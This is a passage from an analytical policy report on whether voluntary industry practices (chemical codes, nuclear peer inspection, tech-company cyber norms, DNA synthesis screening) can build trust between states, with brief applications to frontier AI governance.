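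Now suppose there are ten operators, each with a tenth of the satellites. If all ten are careful, each receives 10, pays 4 and comes out 6 ahead. If none is careful, they all get nothing. But an operator that stops being careful while the other nine continue receives 9 and pays nothing, which is better than 6. Each operator has the same incentive, so all of them may stop, although they would all prefer that everyone stayed careful. A penalty of more than 3 for stopping would keep them careful.

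The example predicts that small companies will tend to free ride, and that an industry of only small companies will need some kind of penalty. It also predicts that a dominant company will pay for care that benefits its smaller competitors, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. SpaceX fits this prediction fairly well, since it owns most of the satellites in orbit and moves them at a lower collision risk than the Space Safety Coalition's code requires. But the numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that care costs every operator the same, when a large fleet costs more to run carefully.

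*Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the chemical industry by the Criminology Research Council, suggests that most companies may comply with an industry code voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free riders to comply too.

### When a promise is worth believing

A company's practice can build confidence abroad only if a suspicious government has some reason to believe the company will keep it up. One such reason is a costly signal, an act that shows intent because someone who did not mean it would lose by doing it. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A state can sink costs by spending resources now, whatever happens later, or it can tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it backs down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of mobilising troops in a crisis. Mobilisation is expensive, and it also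 leaves the country better placed to win a war, so its threat to fight becomes easier to believe.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) extended the list to four. In 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to artificial intelligence. It covers companies as well as governments, and includes a case study of how developers release large language models.

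| Signal | When the sender pays | CSET's example in AI | What would put off an insincere company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A good chance that someone detects and punishes a breach |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | Facilities that are of little use for anything else |
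| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, while the commitment lasts | Continued verification of AI systems | Being unable to stop without others noticing |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can recover some of the money | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Recovering the money only by acting as promised |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without some loss. This definition fits tied hands well, but a company bears sunk costs whether or not it keeps its word. Sunk costs are therefore evidence of sincerity only when an insincere company would not think them worth bearing.

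Whether tying hands works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company planning to break a promise would gain 6 from being believed and lose 8 if exposed. If exposure is certain, the company loses 2 overall by making the false promise. If outsiders have only an even chance of catching it, the expected loss falls to 4 and the false promise is worth making. The UN space experts' questions about who can confirm a measure, and how, therefore matter as much as the wording of the promise.

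Many company promises fail this test. The Space Safety Coalition's code fails because nobody checks whether its endorsers follow it. A statement of AI principles also fails if no outsider could identify a breach.

A company's promise is more credible when a customer can enforce it in court, when an inspector can report a breach to an insurer, or when keeping it means losing business. During Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its AI, several defence contractors began moving to other suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Anthropic would have had little reason to accept that loss if it did not care about its limits, so the loss was evidence of its intentions, though not of the US government's.

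Even an expensive promise may not last. Patell and Guest identify two problems for governments that also apply to companies. First, the gains from breaking a promise may grow to exceed a penalty that seemed large when the company made the promise. Second, the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects something like the first problem in AI, where it says developers' voluntary commitments to share information with the US government are likely to be insufficient as transparency becomes more costly.

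### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The US chemical industry is an unusually good place to test whether a promise without penalties changes what companies do. Since 1987 the government has required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare companies that joined the industry's programme with those that did not.

The Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what a company should do but not what results it should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by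 using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because US competition law limits how far companies in the same industry can punish one another.

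King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its reported emissions were above or below that estimate.

Their results on who joined match Olson's theory. Larger companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that concentrated on chemicals and those whose names or brands business students recognised. But companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to join, perhaps because they wanted help to improve or the protection of a respectable label.

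In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than other companies, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it.

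The comparison is complicated, however, because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that found pollution hardest to cut were also the keenest to join, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used reasons for joining that should not have directly affected the plant under study. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If pressure in New Jersey forced Dow to clean up a plant there, joining would become cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure would not directly reduce emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

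In this comparison, members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equaled nearly four years of progress. Its exact size is uncertain. The draft of the study, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, also found no average reduction, but it found air pollution increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the analysis. The method would also give misleading results if improvements at one plant made it much cheaper for the same company's other plants to improve.

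### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

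This result also depends heavily on how the researchers corrected for companies' decisions to join. In the raw figures, member plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The estimated reduction was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

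Still, the programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. A company that prevents an explosion avoids lawsuits and may pay less for insurance, and it can often make a plant safer by getting senior managers to pay attention. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign safety reports and discuss their record with their peers. Cutting emissions, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and a company might gain nothing from cutting pollutants that the law did not restrict. In Olson's terms, preventing accidents pays for itself more often, so a company has less reason to leave it to others.

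Researchers had often blamed a lack of outside checks for the disappointing pollution results. King and Lenox proposed that a code needs "informed outsiders" who can find and punish breaches, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limited their warning to programmes without independent certification. The chemical association has required third-party certification since 2005, which allowed researchers to test the idea.

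*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. A certifier can confirm that a company follows a management practice without requiring it to emit less, and someone still has to act on a bad result.

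The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that third parties audit nearly 1,200 member facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, that figure cannot show whether the programme caused the reduction.

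### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of the institute, Rees considers it a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the operators.

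INPO relies on inspectors who know how to run a reactor. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to learn from INPO's methods, and described them in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two reviewing their findings.

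INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operating companies and read out the grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Executives in the chemical industry also met and put pressure on one another, but nuclear executives had detailed findings from outside inspectors, which made a poor record harder to excuse.

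INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO could also escalate a dispute with a company. INPO's chief executive first contacts the company's chief executive, then its board of directors if necessary, and INPO can finally suspend the company's membership. INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but suspension would have limited the company's ability to buy insurance. The operators' collective insurer could read INPO's inspection reports, and slides from a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, list premiums and coverage among the things a plant's grade affected. These insurance consequences resemble the penalty in the example with ten operators, where a charge of more than 3 removes the reason to stop being careful.

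The law gave the operators a direct financial stake in their competitors' safety, in addition to a shared reputation to protect. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a major accident at one plant could oblige every licensed operator to contribute to the cost, as Reddy explains in a newsletter comparing nuclear insurance with AI liability.

INPO had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its reports on individual plants confidential, but it notified the NRC of serious problems. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC by the time they wrote, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown.

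Plants improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have generated at full power and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective exposure to radiation and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about one-seventh of their 1980s levels.

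The figures are INPO's own, and they do not separate its influence from that of the NRC, new equipment or greater experience. Every American operator joined, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common difficulty in industries with few companies. The evidence that INPO worked therefore rests on a weaker research design than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution, even though the improvement at nuclear plants was much larger. INPO also did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 it had to tell all its members to learn from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated. INPO found that weaknesses in safety culture had contributed.

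### Why nuclear operators had more reason to comply

Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. INPO had all three. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that checks achieve little by themselves, so the difference between the two programmes probably lies more in what followed a bad inspection. A nuclear operator could face pressure from its peers, board and insurer, and eventually from a regulator able to close the plant. A chemical company that neglected its code faced mild pressure from an association that had never expelled anyone for doing so.

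Safety also made nuclear operators money. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity, and recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The accident results for Responsible Care fit this explanation. They suggest that a code without strong penalties can work when the company that pays for the required conduct also benefits from it.

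Nuclear operators also had little to lose by helping one another. James Ellis, who headed INPO, acknowledged that other industries might find its methods hard to copy. In his slides, he pointed out that power companies served different regions and competed little, used essentially the same technology, and had no trade secrets to protect.

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, compete intensely and guard their methods. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, nevertheless see lessons for them in nuclear power and aviation, where industry groups have helped improve safety. The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include most of the leading developers. A contributor to Lawfare notes that membership is voluntary and that the forum has no legal authority or government oversight.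 If INPO worked because a regulator and an insurer could act on its findings, regular meetings between AI companies will not have the same effect.

INPO is also an awkward model for confidence-building between states, because it keeps its grades secret. Secrecy probably makes operators more frank, but a foreign government learns little from inspections whose results it cannot see. Providing technical help across borders is easier. INPO works with the World Association of Nuclear Operators to collect and share operating data worldwide, and its executives report that it has helped bring a new type of reactor into operation in China.

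Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to rules INPO had developed for large conventional reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that new reactor companies tend to question anything that does not contribute directly to profit, and they have not yet seen how much money reliability can save.

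Olson's theory predicts this reluctance from small companies that would bear the cost of oversight while sharing its benefits with the whole industry. The regulator may also become less of a threat. The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections of power plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture as the reason, which he credits largely to INPO. Insurers could still lead the newcomers to reconsider, because they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

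## What happened when technology companies proposed rules for states in cyberspace?

The chemical and nuclear codes covered what companies did at their own plants, but in February 2017 Microsoft proposed rules for governments. At a security conference in San Francisco, its chief legal officer, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty that would protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime as the original conventions protect them in war. Governments would agree not to attack technology companies or essential services, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them for later attacks.

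Smith argued that companies own the cables, data centres and laptops that states fight over, and that the companies' engineers deal with the damage. *Assembling Publics* (Liebetrau and Monsees, 2023) quotes him calling the technology industry "the world's first responders".

### A treaty that few governments wanted

Governments had been discussing rules for states in cyberspace in UN expert groups since 2004. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* (Rupp, 2026) reports that these groups first affirmed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 produced 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. The next group broke up in June 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on how the law applied, including when a state could respond to a cyberattack in self-defence.

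Smith presented Microsoft's proposal four months before that failure, so the failure did not prompt it. Microsoft had been publishing ideas for cyber norms since 2013, when the UN talks were going well. Its effort, like the satellite operators' data-sharing association, began before diplomacy stalled.

Governments showed little enthusiasm for Microsoft's proposed convention. Hurel and Cruz Lobato report in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* that officials pointed to existing initiatives and struggled to see what a new convention would add. Other sceptics replied that some of the danger came from insecure software, a difficult criticism for Microsoft as a software maker. A contributor to War on the Rocks wrote that the plan "stalled amid diplomatic wrangling".

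### Three texts in one year

Microsoft's earlier papers had drawn two complaints. In 2015, officials asked why it had written norms for states but none for industry. When it added some for industry in 2016, critics asked why only one company was making the case. Another War on the Rocks article describes the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018 as partly an answer to both complaints. The 34 companies that signed it at launch made promises about their own conduct.

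Siemens had launched a Charter of Trust with other large companies two months earlier, and the French government followed in November with the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. None of the three is legally binding.

| | Charter of Trust | Tech Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Siemens and other large companies | Technology companies | States, companies and civil society groups |
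| Main promise | Build security into products and supply chains | Protect all customers, and do not help governments attack innocent citizens and enterprises | Support nine principles, including protection of elections and of the internet's core |
| What it asks of states | Common rules and certification for critical systems | Nothing directly | Support for the same principles as everyone else |
| Who could confirm it | Customers and suppliers, through contracts | Hardly anyone, since governments make such requests in secret | No one has that job |

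The Charter of Trust is the least ambitious politically and the easiest to enforce, because a large manufacturer can refuse to buy from a careless supplier. In 2019 Siemens began writing minimum security requirements into its suppliers' contracts. But a rival government learns little from a secure supply chain about what Germany's intelligence services are doing.

The Tech Accord deals with something states do fear, which is that a foreign software company might help its own government break into their systems. But its promise not to help attack "innocent" targets is vague. The text doesn't define the word, so a signatory could help with an attack on a foreign army, or on a company it considered guilty of something. Global Partners Digital (2018), a London digital rights organisation, asked what a signatory would do if a government demanded private data and cited secret intelligence of an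 urgent threat. The text mentioned only public reporting on goals the companies had yet to define.

Eight years later, there is still little evidence to show whether signatories refuse government requests. The "no offense" section of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report* describes the coalition's part in the Pall Mall Process, talks on commercial spyware led by Britain and France, but the report gives no example of a refusal.

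The coalition has grown to 150 companies, but 60 percent of them are North American and only 5 percent are from the Asia-Pacific region. Microsoft and Facebook had signed by June 2018, but Apple, Amazon and Google had not, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*.

The Paris Call, which Microsoft informally helped to write, attracted the widest support, with 81 states and more than 700 companies supporting it by 2023. The United States did not join until 2021, and Russia and China still have not, so it has not brought together the governments that most distrust one another.

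### What scholars found

Political scientists call someone who campaigns for a new standard of behaviour a norm entrepreneur. In the usual account, the campaigner first persuades a few governments. If support reaches a tipping point, other governments follow under pressure to conform, and eventually nobody questions the standard.

Hurel and Cruz Lobato analysed Microsoft's white papers, blog posts and public statements. Companies normally change their own conduct and then press their competitors to do the same, but they found that Microsoft also wanted to change how states behave and set up a diplomacy team to do it. They mainly criticise other scholars for concentrating on states and overlooking this kind of campaign. Their method shows what Microsoft wanted better than what it achieved, and they say the effect of the proposed convention remained to be seen.

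In a 2020 case study of the Tech Accord, Gorwa and Peez called it a major departure from earlier efforts because companies led it instead of states. They were wary of Microsoft's ambitions. Liebetrau and Monsees quote them as saying that the company wanted "the seat at the head" of the table, not just a place at it.

Liebetrau and Monsees object on democratic grounds. They interpreted documents and speeches from 2013 onward and drew on workshops and conferences where Microsoft staff took part. In their reading, Microsoft treats people as "citizen-users", whose safety comes partly from a customer agreement. Customers have to pay for protection that citizens can claim from the state as a right. Microsoft kept asking governments to act, so they do not think companies simply gained power at the expense of states. Their interpretation covers one company and does not measure whether any government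 changed its behaviour.

None of the three studies gives evidence that a state attacked less because of a company's campaign. That would be hard to show, because governments rarely admit to attacks they carry out, let alone those they call off.

### Shut out in 2022

UN talks resumed in a working group open to every member state. Over 100 non-governmental organisations contributed to the first such group. For the second, which ran from 2021 to 2025, states agreed that any one of them could block an organisation's application to take part.

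On 30 June 2022 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord learned that a veto had kept it out of the UN's open-ended working group (OEWG). In *Industry Perspective Rejected*, the coalition complained that it was hard to imagine a forum that could benefit more from its participation. Of 86 applicants, 54 got in, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. The other 32 included Microsoft, the London think tank Chatham House and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association of people who deal with cyberattacks.

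According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Russia blocked 27 organisations, which would leave about five blocked by Ukraine. Ukraine objected to groups based in Russia, saying it considered them linked to the government, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7*. The 32 blocked organisations included the Russian security company Kaspersky and MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats.

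That December, Russia's delegate defended the vetoes and accused some supposedly independent companies and researchers of distorting facts for political ends (Russia, 2022).

A Russian official would have some reason to doubt that the Tech Accord is neutral, even if the charge is self-serving. In 2017 Smith promised to defend customers everywhere, including in Moscow. After the 2022 invasion, Microsoft moved Ukrainian government data to its European data centres, and Liebetrau and Monsees note the argument that help from technology companies spared Ukraine a major blow from cyberattacks. The coalition's 2026 report lists Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as states widely recognised to be among the most active sponsors of cyberattacks. The list may well be accurate, but a body that publicly accuses a government is badly placed to reassure it.

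The talks between states collapsed in 2017 but later made progress without most of the companies. Between 2022 and 2024, states agreed on eight confidence-building measures for cyberspace, including a worldwide directory of technical and diplomatic contacts. In July 2025, they agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

### A permanent body with the same veto

The Global Mechanism first met on 30 and 31 March 2026 to settle its organisation. It works in five-year cycles, with a formal plenary session in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two informal groups, one on specific threats and one on helping states build their defences, can make recommendations to the plenary. Russia opened the March meeting by disputing how the chair had been nominated and insisting on consensus for every decision, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks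 off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

Rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, let accredited organisations, including companies, attend plenaries, submit papers and speak in a dedicated session, but only states negotiate and decide. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. The chair then has up to three months to consult the objecting state informally. She can ask the members to reverse the veto only if there is consensus, so the objecting state can keep its veto in place.

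States used their power to object to organisations' participation more heavily in 2026 than in 2022. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of 92 organisations failed to get in, and that Russia alone objected to 43. The European Union's delegate put the number of applicants at 70, which probably leaves out organisations that already had consultative status at the UN.

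The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, consulted all eight objecting states, but none relented, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia's delegate told the July plenary that the organisations Russia had refused made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyberattacks, and complained that other states had rejected Russian groups.

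Days before that session, 37 organisations and individuals, including Microsoft, the Tech Accord and FIRST, protested against the vetoes in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They said that vetoes on this scale had become a general bar on outside participation. The statement does not list who was blocked, and signing it does not show that an organisation was blocked, because FIRST signed and was admitted. Other sources identify some of the organisations that were blocked and some that were admitted.

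| Organisation | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Blocked | Admitted, spoke in July |
| Chatham House | Blocked | Admitted, spoke in July |
| MGIMO | Blocked | Admitted, spoke in July |
| EU Institute for Security Studies | | Blocked |
| Global Partners Digital | | Blocked |
| Oxford Information Labs | | Blocked |

Three organisations, including one from Moscow, were admitted after an earlier refusal, so a veto is not always permanent. A second Russian body, the National Association for International Information Security (NAIIS), won approval on 1 June. NAIIS (2026) plans to use its place to promote a binding UN convention. Microsoft also called for a treaty, in 2017, but the Tech Accord opposes the one Russia and its partners now propose, because it expects that treaty to give governments sweeping powers over the internet.

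Fourteen accredited organisations asked to speak in July, according to the United Nations transcript of their session. Neither Microsoft nor the Tech Accord was among them. The only cybersecurity company to speak was IMQ Intuity, an Italian firm that simulates attacks to test its clients' defences.

The vetoes hurt small states, among others. New Zealand's delegate said the country does not always have ready access to outside specialists, and Kiribati's said technical partners had helped build its national defences. Both countries can still hear from the blocked organisations in the informal groups, which are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Canada, Switzerland, Portugal and Colombia insisted in July that the vetoes do not apply there. Hakmeh and Kaspar, whose own organisations are among those blocked, value these groups but argue that advice has less influence once negotiators have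 settled their positions.

### What security teams were already doing

While companies and diplomats argued over who could take part in talks, engineers were cooperating across borders as part of their ordinary work. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is more than 35 years old and has 874 member teams from governments, companies and universities in 118 countries.

If a hospital in one country comes under attack from computers in another, its security team can find its counterpart there through FIRST or a similar network and send it the addresses of the attacking machines. The second team can have the machines disconnected, and may discover that a criminal in a third country hijacked them. The teams can do this without involving diplomats. In July FIRST's representative told delegates that teams routinely exchange warnings and coordinate their defences in real time,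 often through informal channels.

This opens a channel, which is one of the four things a company practice would need to do in place of a state measure. It can also correct a dangerous mistake about who is behind an attack, because attackers often hide behind other people's equipment. In April 2026, security agencies from ten countries warned that hackers linked to China were using large networks of hijacked devices to hide this way.

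Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws in software before anyone exploits them.

1. A researcher finds a flaw and tells the maker privately.
2. The two agree on a date for publishing it, often about 90 days away.
3. The maker writes a fix and releases it.
4. The flaw gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that defenders everywhere can refer to it by the same number.

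The researcher gets credit, the maker avoids a scandal and customers get the fix, so everyone involved has a reason to take part. Olson's theory suggests that a voluntary practice needs such incentives if nobody can punish those who stay out.

AI is now testing how many software flaws people can report, fix and publish. In April 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, access to a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system.

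Neither practice limits what states do. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, told the July session that limits are difficult in this field because observers cannot watch computer code the way they can count guns and follow troops, and nobody can gather malware in one place and lock it up.

States have still borrowed from the engineers. Under two of the 2015 norms, states should encourage the reporting of software flaws and should not attack one another's emergency response teams. The UN's directory of contacts officially does part of what FIRST had done for decades. But in July 2025, states dropped or postponed a proposal on disclosure because it lacked broad support, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

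### Can companies govern only themselves?

One explanation for this record is that companies succeed at governing their own conduct but fail to govern that of states. This explanation fits the stalled convention and the busy incident-response networks, but several cases count against it.

The Tech Accord covers companies' own conduct, and there is little evidence that it has constrained anyone. The Paris Call shows that a company can help get governments to sign a text about state behaviour if a government sponsors it. But signing requires little of governments, and their unverified promises seem to be no more effective than companies'. Governments also signed a code of practice on spyware under the Pall Mall Process in 2025, and a Ukrainian study cited by the Tech Accord found little evidence that any of them had changed their behaviour.

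Rival states don't always need companies or the UN to cooperate. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that Russian and American authorities still worked together on some cybercrime cases in 2022, the year Russia kept Microsoft's coalition out of the working group.

The practitioners' networks are also less independent of governments than their success suggests. In 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions, and in March 2022 it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine. Three months later FIRST was among the organisations vetoed at the UN. Global Partners Digital (2022) reported that Russia had blocked incident responders there, though the timing doesn't prove that it was retaliating. The suspensions cut contacts between security teams when Russia and its opponents had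 more reason than usual to misread a cyberattack.

The CVE list, which defenders in China and Russia also rely on, depends heavily on money from the US government. That funding came within a day of running out in April 2025, and Washington could still stop paying. The Tech Accord wants governments around the world to share the cost.

Governments can also change by law how software flaws are disclosed. Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws to a government ministry within two days. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it, following good practice. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well. American agencies keep some flaws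 secret for their own use, under a review process that the White House made public in 2017.

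## How did DNA synthesis companies' screening rules reach governments?

Governments took most of their rules on synthetic DNA from the companies that sell it, whereas they borrowed a few practices from cybersecurity engineers. A researcher submits a genetic sequence to one of these companies online and receives the DNA by post, without needing the organism it came from. Nearly all customers want it for ordinary research, but a few might want to build a pathogen, so the larger companies check both the order and the customer. These checks began as an industry practice, and governments have since included them in official guidance, funding rules and draft laws, while the treaty that bans biological weapons still has no inspectors.

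### A treaty without inspectors

The Ad Hoc Group of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came close to an inspection system before the United States abandoned the talks. In April 2001, after six years of negotiation, its chair proposed a compromise text. Under that text, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) summarises it, states would have declared the facilities most easily converted to weapons work. Other states could have asked questions about a declaration, and those questions might have led to a visit. Inspectors would also have visited some sites at random and investigated when one state accused another of making or using biological weapons.

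On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the text would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). The talks might have failed anyway, because other states were refusing to agree until their own demands were met. That December the United States proposed ending the whole process, and delegates suspended the treaty's review conference on its last day, as Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*.

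Verification is now one of seven topics before the working group that BWC members set up in 2022. The group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, and a seventh revision of the draft final report followed six days later, according to CBW Events. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress in August on a mechanism for reviewing new science. Delegates still disagreed strongly about exports. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse exports. UNODA lists the tenth session, the last one planned, for 7 to 11 December 2026. Any report agreed there will only recommend measures to a review conference in 2027.

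### Why companies started checking orders

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the companies' screening to a series of scares. The companies were not trying to replace the lost protocol. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech tested software that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens controlled by US law. The company kept customers' designs confidential by not sending their sequences to an outside database. In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material.

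In 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, and companies also feared that filling a legitimate order could make them accomplices. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London.

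That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The industry came close to choosing a weaker standard in 2009. An association founded by German companies was finishing a code under which human experts would examine worrying matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed an automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. This would be faster and cheaper but would catch less. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many companies already did better than the automatic check, and the proposal's supporters withdrew it by September.

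On 19 November 2009, the same two manufacturers joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The consortium's protocol closely resembled the German code, including its use of human experts. The US government published its own draft guidance eight days later.

### What the consortium asks of its members

The consortium's protocol has had the same five parts since 2009. The current version, 3.0, dates from September 2024.

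1. Check the sequence. Software compares each order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with public databanks. An expert reviews worrying matches, and the company then accepts the order, asks for more information or refuses.
2. Check the customer. The company confirms who is buying and, for a sensitive sequence, what the buyer wants it for. It sells DNA from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories in government, universities, non-profit institutes and industry. It sells such DNA to resellers only if they identify the final user.
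3. Keep records of every sequence check for at least eight years.
4. Refuse suspicious orders and report them.
5. Follow the laws that apply, such as export controls.

The consortium's members account for a majority of the global market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true if a few large companies sell most of the DNA. Some of the other 600 or so may screen without advertising it.

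### From the protocol to official texts

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its final screening guidance in 2010 and said it had taken existing industry protocols into account. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it as the science changed and would not need to create a regulator. Some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted.

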